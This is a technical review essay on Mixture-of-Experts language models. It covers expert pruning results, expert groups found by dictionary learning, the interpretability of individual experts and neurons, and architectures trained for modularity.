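Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, searched Mixtral 8x7B for small sets of experts to keep, without fine-tuning the model. (An earlier section compares the scoring rules of a different team with the same name.) Mixtral has 8 experts in each of its 32 layers, so there are 70 ways to keep four experts in one layer and about 10<sup>59</sup> ways to do so across all 32. For most tasks, Liu and colleagues divided the layers into four blocks and kept the same-numbered experts in every layer of a block, which leaves about 24 million possibilities.

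Liu and colleagues searched the possible selections of experts with a method modeled on evolution. It starts with random selections and measures how accurately the model performs the task with each one. It then combines two of the best selections, swaps some experts at random, and tests the result. After 40 rounds, they took the best selection and tested it on new questions.

The table shows the average score on ten tasks, most of them short questions about a text. The intact model scored 62.4.

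| Experts kept per layer | Random selection | Selection found by search | Same selection after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 44.9 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| 2 of 8 | 24.2 | 59.7 | 65.6 |

Mixtral runs two experts per token, so when only two are left in a layer, both run on every token and the router can only adjust how much each contributes to the output. The model still scored nearly as well as the intact one, so sending different tokens to different experts hardly seems to matter for these tasks.

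Surprisingly, removing half the experts improved the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the router works better with fewer experts to choose from. The scoring may also have contributed, because the model writes its answers freely and a program checks them against a template. With two random experts per layer, the model scored 15.5 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so many of its outputs were probably not valid answers. A search for the most accurate set of experts will therefore favor those that help the model answer in the expected form.

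### Why merging muddies the result

In a further 160 rounds of search, Liu and colleagues tried to recover what the deleted experts had known. They replaced the parameters θ of each remaining expert *j* with a weighted sum of the parameters of all eight original experts:

$$\theta'_j = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \omega_{ji}\,\theta_i$$

The search adjusted the coefficients ω, along with similar coefficients for the router. The final coefficients stayed close to those of simple selection, but the average score rose by 4 to 6 points.

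These higher scores come from merged experts that did not exist in the original model, so they do not show that four of the original experts are sufficient. Merging is effectively a form of training. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Mixtral without removing any experts, the average on eight of the tasks rose from 56.5 to 73.2. The merged model with four experts per layer averages 69.8 on the same tasks, which is better than the original full model but worse than the full model with the same tuning.

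Lasby and colleagues explain why merging changes what a layer computes. The ratio between two experts' routing weights varies from token to token, but a merged expert has to use a fixed ratio. If *r* is the first expert's share of the pair's routing weight at a token and α is its fixed share in the merged expert, the squared error is

$$(g_1+g_2)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\|E_1-E_2\|^2$$

This error is zero at every token only if the ratio never changes or the two experts always give the same output. The formula treats merging as a blend of the experts' outputs, which is a simplification because engineers blend their parameters. Pruning also causes errors, but it leaves the remaining experts unchanged, so it is the cleaner test of whether they are sufficient.

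### Narrow tasks and interchangeable experts

Keeping four experts per layer works less well on a broad test. Liu and colleagues ran the search on 50 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and the pruned model scored 55.4 per cent on those subjects, against 60.7 for the intact model. On the other seven subjects, pruning lowered the score from 72.6 to 62.4. *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) reports that Mixtral loses specialized abilities when a general-purpose rule selects the four experts. When the selection preserved experts with different functions, the model performed 8.92 per cent better on average on four tests of mathematics and programming.

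How much the choice of experts matters depends on the model. In Alibaba's Qwen2-57B, keeping a single random expert per layer gave an average score of 58.1 on five tasks, compared with 71.9 for the intact model, which has 64 experts per layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that this model's experts are unusually alike, though its shared experts may also account for much of that score. In Qwen1.5-MoE, keeping a random half of the experts gave a score of 8.9, while keeping the half found by the search gave 67.9. A subset is therefore sufficient in Qwen2-57B because almost any expert will do, whereas Qwen1.5-MoE needs particular experts.

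### Half of DeepSeek-R1 for one subject

Searching for the best set is much harder in models with hundreds of small experts per layer. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, instead scored each expert in DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. For each subject, they ran 25 sample problems through the model together with its own answers, and calculated

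$$\text{score}(E) = \sum_t g_t\,\|E(h_t)\|\,\big(1-\cos(h_t,\tilde h_t)\big)$$

where *h* is the residual stream at token *t* before the routed experts act and *h̃* is the residual stream afterwards. An expert scores highly if it adds large vectors at tokens where the routed experts together change the direction of the residual stream. In each layer, Dong and colleagues kept the 128 or 64 experts with the highest scores.

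The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of four subjects.

| Routed experts kept per layer | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (USMLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| 128 chosen for the tested subject | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 | 91.7 |
| 64 chosen for the tested subject | 72.8 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 26.6 |
| 128 chosen for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
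| 128 chosen for programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| 128 chosen for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| 128 chosen at random | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 57.7 |

Half the experts are enough for any of these subjects, and a quarter are nearly enough for mathematics and science. With a quarter, DeepSeek-R1's medical score collapses. But the medical score of DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same architecture but does not write out long reasoning, falls only from 87.5 to 84.6. Medical knowledge may therefore fit into a quarter of the experts. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning harms a reasoning model's ability to produce long answers.

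These groups are still very large. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers with experts, so even keeping 64 per layer leaves 3,712 in total. The results don't show that a subject depends on a single expert or a handful, although they don't rule out that a smaller set would work.

The random selections are a poor control because they probably discard some super experts. Only about 1 in 32 random halves would keep all five of DeepSeek-R1's routed super experts, so a random half could fail at mathematics because it lacks super experts, even if it kept every mathematics specialist.

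Experts chosen for another subject are a better control, since the same super experts matter in every subject and a score based on output size should tend to keep them. The choice of subject still matters a great deal. The half chosen for mathematics solved 79.2 per cent of the AIME problems, while the half chosen for programming solved 38.0 per cent. In medicine, the halves chosen for mathematics and programming did worse than a random half, which suggests that selecting for those subjects removes experts needed for medicine.

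The subjects also have many experts in common. Dong and colleagues averaged the experts' scores across subjects to choose one half to keep for all of them. With only that half, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 61.5 per cent on eight tests, compared with 67.2 per cent with all its experts.

### Removing the experts that only one subject uses

Dong and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They ranked the experts by total routing weight on mathematics, programming and science, and removed those in the top 128 for one subject but not the other two.

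| Experts removed | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used mainly for mathematics | −9.8 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| Used mainly for programming | +1.6 | −6.6 | +0.8 |
| Used mainly for science | +2.3 | −2.3 | −11.8 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. Each group matters mostly for its own subject, and general damage to the model cannot explain this pattern because every group serves as a control for the others. This is some of the clearest evidence that groups of experts are specific to a subject. But at least 83 per cent of the original score remains in each case, so most of the ability must come from experts that several subjects use, or from experts that can replace those removed.

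It is less clear what the groups specialize in. When Dong and colleagues chose the experts using mathematical text of the kind used in pretraining, instead of solved problems, the AIME score fell from 79.2 to 29.3 per cent. With general web text, it fell to zero. So the experts that suffice for mathematics are the ones DeepSeek-R1 uses to work through problems, and choosing experts using textbooks on the same subject would give a different group.

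### Do other models divide the same way?

Chen and Yao measured how much routing weight would remain in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after keeping 128 of the 256 experts in each layer. On computer code, the half chosen using code kept 81.3 per cent of the weight, while the half chosen using Wikipedia text kept only 38.0 per cent, less than the 50 per cent expected from a random half. The two sets share 58 experts, slightly fewer than the 64 or so expected from two random sets. These figures describe routing, not performance, but they are consistent with the DeepSeek results.

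Some models divide subjects less clearly among their experts. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) describes a model with almost uniform routing, in which the top eight experts for any two subjects overlap by about 45 per cent. Pruning that model for one subject is more likely to remove experts needed for another.

Large models can lose many experts and still perform a particular kind of task. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and accuracy on code generation fell by at most 2 per cent. These pruning results don't show that the remaining experts work as a team, because the results would be the same if each expert contributed separately.

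### Finding groups with dictionary learning

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, argue that experts work in groups spread across layers, and that specialization is a property of these groups. They studied DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which has 1,728 routed experts, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 512, using 2,812 exam questions in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology.

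For each question, they added up the routing weight that every expert received over all tokens. This gives a matrix *X* with one row per expert and one column per question. Dictionary learning then looks for two smaller patterns whose product approximates it:

$$X \approx D\,R$$

Each column of *D* is a group, and its entries show how strongly each expert belongs to that group. Each column of *R* gives the amount of each group needed to rebuild one question's pattern. Suppose there are four experts and two groups, with memberships (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). If the experts received total weights of 2, 5, 0 and 3 on a question, that pattern is twice the first group plus three times the second. The second expert's weight is 5 because it belongs to both groups.

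Many pairs of matrices could approximate *X* equally well. Tang and colleagues therefore penalize using many groups overall and using many groups on any one question. They then split broad groups into narrower ones by applying the same procedure to *D*.

In a question about the radioactive decay of thorium, for example, one broad group covers explanatory words and another is labeled mathematical calculation. The second splits into a group for numbers and a group for symbols. The researchers labeled the groups by giving GPT-4 lists of the words associated with each one and asking for a short description. They acknowledge that nobody systematically checked the labels' accuracy, and call the labels suggestive rather than definitive.

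This example shows only that the group is associated with digits and symbols. It doesn't show what the group's experts do with them, so it doesn't justify a label such as "mathematical calculation".

Tang and colleagues also report that groups are more focused on a single subject than individual experts are. This could happen even if the experts ran independently of each other. Suppose two experts each run on 20 per cent of mathematics tokens and 10 per cent of law tokens, independently within each subject. They then run together on 4 per cent of mathematics tokens and 1 per cent of law tokens. The pair is four times as likely to run on a mathematics token as on a law token, although each expert is only twice as likely to.

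### The compression test

To test whether the groups are useful, Tang and colleagues used them for pruning. They repeatedly dropped the group used least on the questions and recalculated each expert's contribution, until the intended number of experts remained. They removed only routed experts. The table shows the average accuracy of DeepSeek-MoE-16B on five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 0.35.

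| Method | 25% of experts removed | 50% of experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Random removal | 0.524 | |
| Ranking by routing weight (SEER-MoE) | 0.626 | 0.512 |
| Removing experts with little effect on the output (GEM) | 0.628 | 0.529 |
| Removing the least-used groups | 0.650 | 0.552 |

Removing half the experts lowered performance by 14 percentage points, or about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing, though the abstract describes up to 50 per cent fewer experts with minimal loss of performance. In the table, the method leads the next-best one by 2.2 or 2.3 points, and by 1.6 for Phi. The abstract's claim of a 2.5 per cent improvement over existing methods matches the 2.5-point lead in an earlier version, *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which included a sixth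 test.

The improvement is weak evidence that experts work in groups. An expert's contribution score is its total in the product *DR*. Because *DR* approximates *X*, the score is close to the expert's total routing weight. The method therefore starts from nearly the same ranking as SEER-MoE, and the groups affect the result only through the order in which the groups are dropped. The method also used more data. Tang and colleagues estimate that it learned the groups from about 604,000 tokens, while the competing methods needed about 66,000.

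A test by subject is more informative because it covers both whether a group of experts is sufficient and whether it is necessary. When Tang and colleagues kept the experts in the groups for mathematics and pruned others, accuracy in mathematics fell by 5.7 per cent. When they removed the mathematics groups, it fell by 21.7 per cent. (The 2025 version describes a similar test in which they pruned half of Phi's experts.) These experts matter for mathematics, but the model kept 78 per cent of its accuracy without them. They did not compare these groups with experts selected one by one for their routing weight on mathematics, so the result does not show that choosing experts by group works any better.

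### Running together and computing together

Experts can run together regularly without depending on each other. Tang and colleagues give the example of expert 21 in layer 5 and expert 3 in layer 6 of DeepSeek-MoE, which often run on the same input. The residual stream usually changes only a little from one layer to the next, so the two routers receive similar vectors. If both routers respond to digits by selecting these experts, the two will run together whenever a digit appears, but the expert in layer 6 may not use what the expert in layer 5 added.

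Adding up the weights over a whole question can even group experts that never run on the same token. For example, one expert might run only on digits and another only on brackets. Since most mathematics questions contain both, the two experts would tend to end up in the same group.

If two experts compute something together, removing both should have a different effect from the sum of the two separate removals. Applied to Tang and colleagues' groups, this suggests comparing two ways of removing the same number of experts:

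1. Remove a few complete groups.
2. Break up the groups at random and remove the same number of experts, a few from each group, matched for layer and for how often they run on the subject.

If the members of a group depend on each other, removing experts scattered across many groups should do more damage than removing complete groups, because it disables more groups. If the members can replace each other, removing complete groups should do more damage. If the experts run at the same time but contribute separately, the two kinds of removal should do about equal damage.

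Removing a complete group takes several active experts away from the same token, which could cause extra damage even if the experts do not cooperate. The comparison should therefore also include sets of experts from different groups that run together as often as the experts within a group. A more direct test would be to silence the expert in layer 5 and check whether the output of the expert in layer 6 changes in a way that affects the answer.

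Tang and colleagues report none of these comparisons. Their random baseline removes individual experts from the whole model without matching them for how often they are used, and when they drop one of their method's penalties, the method still relies on learned groups. Lu and colleagues come closer to showing that experts work together in their study of factual recall, where they restored a pair of Mixtral experts and tested the two both separately and together.

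## Explaining a model expert by expert

Pruning studies treat experts as parts that engineers can keep or delete. A more ambitious idea is that researchers can explain a model by describing its experts one at a time. An explanation of this kind makes four claims:

1. Each expert has a function that a person can describe.
2. The description predicts what the expert does on new inputs.
3. Removing the expert harms that function and little else.
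4. The separate functions, put together, explain what the model does.

The first two can hold without the others. For example, a label may correctly describe when an expert favors a certain word, even if the model would still produce that word without that expert.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee make the best case for this approach in *The Expert Strikes Back* (ICML 2026). They argue that experts are easier to interpret than the feed-forward networks of ordinary models, looking first at neurons and then at whole experts.

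### Reading a concept from one neuron

Neurons in ordinary language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Herbst and colleagues expected this to happen less in experts, because each expert processes only some of the tokens.

They tested this with sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons can predict a concept. The researchers collect tokens that show the concept, such as tokens inside a superscript, and an equal number that do not. For each neuron *j* with activation *h*, they calculate

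$$a_j = \big|\,\text{mean of } h_j \text{ with the concept} - \text{mean of } h_j \text{ without it}\,\big|$$

They keep the *k* neurons with the largest differences and train a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If the classifier works well with *k* = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept. If it needs dozens of neurons, the concept is spread across many neurons. They measure the classifier's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

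The study covers six Mixture-of-Experts models, six ordinary ones and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code and features of LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the score of the best layer in an ordinary model or the best expert in a Mixture-of-Experts model. The best experts scored higher than the best layers, and the gap was widest with one neuron. OLMoE did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Scores tended to be higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128, did better than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

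However, the method favors experts in two ways. An ordinary model has a few dozen layers from which to pick the best probe, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Herbst and colleagues also test each expert only on the tokens the router sends to it. They start with 5,000 tokens per concept, so if routing were even, each Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 tokens and be tested on a quarter of them, fewer than 80. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples will be too high.

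This filtering can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept, and Herbst and colleagues do not describe restoring it. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens show the concept, a probe that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of about 0.95. That score would reflect which tokens were routed to the expert, not its neurons. Sparser routing usually means more experts to choose from and smaller samples, so these problems could also produce part of the trend across models. Rebalancing the samples and testing the best probes on fresh tokens would show how much of the advantage is real.

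### Labels for about a thousand experts

Herbst and colleagues then had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a label for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. To find typical examples for an expert, they ran two million tokens of varied text through the model in sequences of 32 tokens. They scored each sequence *s* by the largest vector the expert added to the residual stream at any token *x*:

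$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{x \in s}\; g(x)\,\|E(x)\|$$

Gemini received 20 of the 40 highest-scoring sequences, with the expert's tokens marked, and the words that the logit lens decoded from the expert's output. From these, it wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert's role. In a separate step, Gemini received the label and 20 other sequences and judged which ones fit it. Ten of these came from the remaining highest-scoring sequences, and ten were sequences on which other experts in the layer were active.

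Most labels achieved an F1 score above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 exceeded 0.9, whereas always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The labels are therefore informative, but they describe each expert where it acts most strongly. With even routing, an OLMoE expert would run on about 250,000 of the two million tokens. The 40 sequences contain at most 1,280 of these, or about half a per cent, so a label could be accurate on those sequences but tell us little about the other tokens the expert processes.

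Herbst and colleagues examined five labels that failed. Gemini labeled an expert in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. The expert also promotes ordinary verbs such as "call" and "raise" after words like "can" and "to", and the label scored only 0.18. The low score revealed this mistake, but a wrong label can also score well. Gemini labeled expert 60 in layer 9 as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, and that label scored 0.88. After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert recognizes letter patterns common in those names, such as "iy" and "uru". One of its strongest examples is the website GuruFocus, which contains "uru".

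### Prompts written for each expert

Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution to check whether the labeled experts influence predictions. They measured how much an expert's whole output adds to a word's logit, whereas Ying and colleagues had applied the method to single neurons.

The researchers chose ten random experts in each of OLMoE's layers 4, 9 and 14. Gemini wrote 20 prompts for each expert based on its label, and the researchers checked them. Every prompt has a trigger word, at which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

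For most of these prompts, the expert ranked first in its layer, or at least in the top eight, by its contribution to the target word. With prompts written for other experts in the layer, the expert did not run in 80 per cent of cases.

Both figures are less impressive than they seem. Only eight experts run per token, so any active expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. With even routing, an expert is inactive at 87.5 per cent of tokens, so a randomly chosen expert would produce about the same result for the other prompts. The better evidence is that the experts consistently ran on the prompts written for them, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. The labels do predict when an expert runs, although the test slightly favours them because Herbst and colleagues used the token with the highest routing weight when a trigger word consisted of several tokens.

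### Closing brackets and completing game terms

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts mostly perform narrow operations, often within one kind of text, rather than specializing in broad subjects or simply processing particular tokens. For example, expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer promotes the brackets that close LaTeX expressions. Expert 59 in the second-to-last layer runs mainly on words such as "and" and "into" in discussions of role-playing games, where it promotes terms such as "raid" and "dungeon". Some experts do resemble subject specialists, including one in layer 4 that works mostly on legal and patent documents.

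They also measured specialization without labels. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and compared each expert's mix of clusters with the layer's average. A score of 0 means the two are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The table gives the scores for three OLMoE experts, first with 10 broad clusters and then with 5,000 narrow ones.

| Expert | Role according to its label | F1 score of label | Tokens it receives | Tokens it promotes |
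|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.012 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing game terms | 0.82 | 0.028 → 0.102 | 0.106 → 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Non-Western names | 0.88 | 0.112 → 0.176 | 0.033 → 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, but promotes a very different mix. Counting the tokens routed to it would hardly reveal this specialization, which may help explain why the 2024 routing studies disagreed about what experts do.

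Herbst and colleagues also argue that late experts must be narrow specialists because their scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This does not follow, because merging clusters can only hide differences between two mixes, so finer clusters tend to raise the score for any specialist, broad or narrow. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence against broad specialization.

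### How far the evidence meets the four conditions

Most experts in the study have a function that can be described, at least at the tokens where they add the largest vectors. The descriptions also predict fairly well which new prompts will activate an expert. Herbst and colleagues did not remove any experts, so the third condition remains untested.

Herbst and colleagues describe their attribution test as causal, but it measures only an expert's direct contribution, and later layers could compensate for the expert's loss or depend on its output. Engmann and colleagues found that removing single experts from layer 9 of OLMoE had little effect on average, so an expert could contribute more to a word than any other in its layer and still be dispensable. Attribution is closest to a removal test in the last layer, because only the final normalization follows it, but the prompt test did not include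 that layer. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations.

For the bracket expert, such a check could start by setting its output to zero wherever a bracket is due. The probability of the bracket should fall further than when the researcher removes another active expert with a similar routing weight. The loss should barely change on every other token the expert processes. This requirement may be hard to meet, because load balancing gives the expert many other tokens to process.

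The evidence suggests that many experts have a recognizable speciality, though they also do other things. The plain-language summary of *The Expert Strikes Back* goes further than this evidence supports when it suggests that the trend towards running fewer experts at once is making AI more transparent "by design".

### Why a task can need many narrow experts

A task can rely on many experts even if each expert is narrow. To write one line of a solution to a mathematics problem, a model has to produce numbers, operators, units and brackets. If a different narrow expert helps with each, a whole solution may draw on dozens of experts, which fits the large numbers of key experts that Ying and colleagues counted.

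The way a task is scored can make experts appear to be jointly needed even when they compute nothing together. Suppose expert A supplies the digits and expert B the brackets, and an answer counts as correct only if both are right. Removing either expert or both lowers the score from 1 to 0, which gives an interaction of +1, the value for joint need. If the researcher instead gives the model a correct solution and adds up its loss over the tokens, removing A raises the loss at the digits, removing B raises it at the brackets, and removing both raises it by the sum of these increases, so the interaction is zero.

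A complete set of labels would therefore explain part of why tasks need many experts, but not how the experts affect each other. For example, closing a bracket requires detecting that one is open and identifying its type. Expert 17 may do this itself, or earlier layers may do it and write a signal to the residual stream that the expert turns into the right token. The expert's label and attribution score would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change what earlier components write to the residual stream and see how the expert's output changes.

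The router makes this kind of explanation harder because earlier outputs also affect which later experts run. Removing an expert in layer 4 could change which experts run in layer 5. Herbst and colleagues also acknowledge that several experts may represent a concept jointly, in which case no single label would describe it. They leave the question of how experts combine into longer computations, including groups that span several layers, to future work. The fourth condition, that the functions together explain behavior, is therefore the furthest from being met.

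### Training a model so that its experts separate

Some researchers try to build modular models instead of looking for modules in existing ones. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, give each layer 262,144 very small experts, in the hope that each will hold a single kind of knowledge. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so the model assembles each expert from two halves. In one version, it combines one of 512 lower halves *U* with one of 512 upper halves *V*:

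$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where σ is a simple nonlinear function and *b* and *c* are learned constants. A penalty during training encourages the routers to choose halves with high confidence.

Park and colleagues report that different groups of experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge, and that they can manipulate what the model knows about particular domains and languages without degrading its general performance. This is close to the third condition, but for groups of experts chosen by subject, not for single experts. General performance is also a weak check, because an average over many tests could hide damage to a neighboring subject. A single expert is harder to isolate, because it shares one half or the other with 1,022 other experts, and deleting its parameters would change all of them.

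The better of two versions of Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1 per cent on eight tests, slightly below the 52.0 per cent of an ordinary model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text. Monet also loses much of the usual saving in computation, because it runs all the halves and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, dispute that Monet's design makes a model easier to interpret. They argue that Monet's experts can't work independently because they share halves with one another. They propose MoE-X, a model whose experts use a function that sets negative activations to zero and whose router favors experts that it estimates will have few active neurons.

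They compared the designs by training small models on records of chess games, where a neuron can be checked against the board position to see whether it tracks something meaningful. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each board property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
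|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard Mixture-of-Experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard Mixture-of-Experts model does better than the ordinary one, which agrees with the probing results of Herbst and colleagues. But it also has four times as many neurons to pick the best from, so this comparison has a similar weakness. MoE-X improves reconstruction but hardly changes coverage. On web text, its perplexity was 6 per cent higher than the standard model's at the smaller of two sizes and 4 per cent lower at the larger, so the design does not consistently raise perplexity. These tests are about neurons and do not show whether an expert can be removed cleanly.

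### Modules made of many experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, aim for separate groups of experts instead of separate individuals. (This is another Wang than the lead authors of the earlier studies.) They rely on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. During training, the router averages its scores *p* over all *T* tokens of a document and selects a pool of *d* experts:

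$$\text{pool} = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

For every token in the document, the router must then choose the active experts from this pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with others. The usual load-balancing penalty evens out expert use over a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the penalty over many documents at once.

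This model has 128 experts per layer. They trained it and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens each. For each exam subject, they then kept only the experts with the highest average routing scores. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 15 |

The standard model scores 42.4 per cent on MMLU with all its experts, so a loss of 15 points leaves it close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. EMO also fell to guessing level when Wang and colleagues kept only small random sets of its experts, so its groups are specific. This separation seems to depend on training, since even a more elaborate method of choosing experts did not make small subsets of the standard model perform well.

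With all experts available, EMO scores slightly lower than the standard model on four of five sets of tests. The largest drops are from 13.9 to 12.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 59.7 to 57.9 on tests that require written answers. EMO scores 0.4 points higher on MMLU.

These experiments show that a group of experts, together with attention and the shared expert, is sufficient for a subject. They do not show that the group is necessary, or that removing it would spare other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content as future work. In a preliminary test of whether modules fit back together, they trained a 32-expert subset further and returned it to the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset alone. So even in a model designed for modularity, a module's performance depends on what else is present.

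*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) comes closest to creating removable modules. The researchers add experts to a model and use selective training updates and separate routing to move hazardous knowledge into them. They can then delete these experts before releasing the model publicly, while authorized users keep the full version. The two versions have almost the same general capability.

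On the base model, however, the result that matches the strongest methods for erasing knowledge came from deleting the experts and then lightly editing the remaining parameters with a method called RMU. Some of the hazardous knowledge therefore probably lay outside the deleted experts. The researchers also decided in advance what the new experts should contain. Their success shows that training can create a removable module for a chosen subject, but not that ordinary training produces one for arithmetic or any other ability.

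## Neurons of one domain spread over many experts

Most of the researchers discussed so far studied whole experts and asked how many a task needs. But an expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and those that matter for mathematics could be spread over many experts, alongside neurons that matter for medicine. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues look for such sets of neurons in six models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash.

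### A score for every neuron

The score uses the same three quantities as the logit calculation of Ying and colleagues: the neuron's fixed output vector *d*, its activation *a* and its expert's routing weight *g*. With *t* for the tokens in a body of text *D*, the score of neuron *j* in expert *i* is

$$I_{ij}(D) = \|d_{ij}\|\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big)^2}$$

where *g* is zero if the router did not choose the expert. Suppose that *d* has length 2 and the expert runs on two tokens, with routing weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and activations of 1.5 and −4. The products are 0.3 and −0.4, the root of their summed squares is 0.5, and the score is 1.

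A neuron scores highly when it adds a lot to the residual stream, either because its contributions are large or because its expert runs often. The score does not measure whether the neuron helps the prediction, which is what Ying and colleagues tried to measure when they used neurons to count key experts. Two neurons that cancel each other out can both score highly. *TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) accounts for direction when pruning by measuring how far each neuron's output points the same way as the output of its whole expert.

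Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons on nine groups of text. General chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each have two groups, one of written text and one of multiple-choice questions, and the ninth group is computer code. The researchers used 64 documents from each group to select the highest-scoring neurons in every layer and another 64 to check the selection.

### How closely the neurons follow the subject

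Among the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each sample, two samples from the same group had 58 to 74 per cent in common, depending on the model, and two from different groups had 15 to 24 per cent. In an OLMoE layer, each sample's set contains 4,096 neurons. About 3,045 of these recur in a second sample from the same group and about 970 in a sample from another group, whereas two random sets would share 256.

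However, two samples from the same group also share a format and come from the same datasets. Averaged over all models and selection rates, the neuron overlap between samples from the same group was 61 per cent for written text and 67 per cent for multiple choice. It was 35 per cent between written and multiple-choice texts on the same subject, which come mostly from different datasets, and about 17 per cent between different groups. The subject therefore makes a difference, but much of the agreement within a group seems to come from format and source, so a "mathematics neuron" in this study may be specific to one kind of mathematical text.

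Vocabulary explains less of the result. Zhou and colleagues found 6 to 11 tokens, depending on the model, that occurred in every sample, and recalculated the scores using only those tokens. In OLMoE, the overlap between groups rose from 24 to 48 per cent, so some of the difference between subjects comes from vocabulary. But the overlap within groups also rose, and the gap between within-group and between-group overlap remained 74 to 91 per cent as large. The models therefore use different neurons for the same token in different contexts, which the routing counts behind the 2024 dispute could not show.

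### Many experts, unevenly used

The neurons for one group of text are spread unevenly across multiple experts. When the top 1 per cent of neurons were selected, 53 to 84 per cent of them were in the 10 per cent of experts that had the most. When 12.5 per cent were selected, that share fell to between 36 and 62 per cent.

This concentration could by itself make two samples agree. Suppose an expert has 1,000 neurons and supplies 400 to the set from each sample. Even if it supplied a random 400 each time, about 160 would coincide. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of neurons from each expert fixed and calculated the overlap that random choices within the experts would produce:

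$$\text{expected overlap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{c_i\,c'_i}{N}$$

Here *K* is the size of each set, *N* is the number of neurons in an expert, and *c* and *c′* are the numbers of neurons from expert *i* in the two sets. At 6.25 per cent selection, the expected overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B is 37.7 per cent and the actual overlap is 66.1 per cent. In Qwen1.5-MoE, they are 17.7 and 57.8 per cent. The actual overlap was higher than expected in every layer and every group of text, so the samples share particular neurons within experts as well as the experts themselves.

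The control leaves open whether those neurons depend on the subject, because some neurons might produce large outputs on any text. A second calculation addresses this. If every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for all subjects, an expert that supplied 400 neurons for mathematics and 100 for medicine would supply the same 100 to both. The overlap between subjects would then be

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \min(c_i, c'_i)$$

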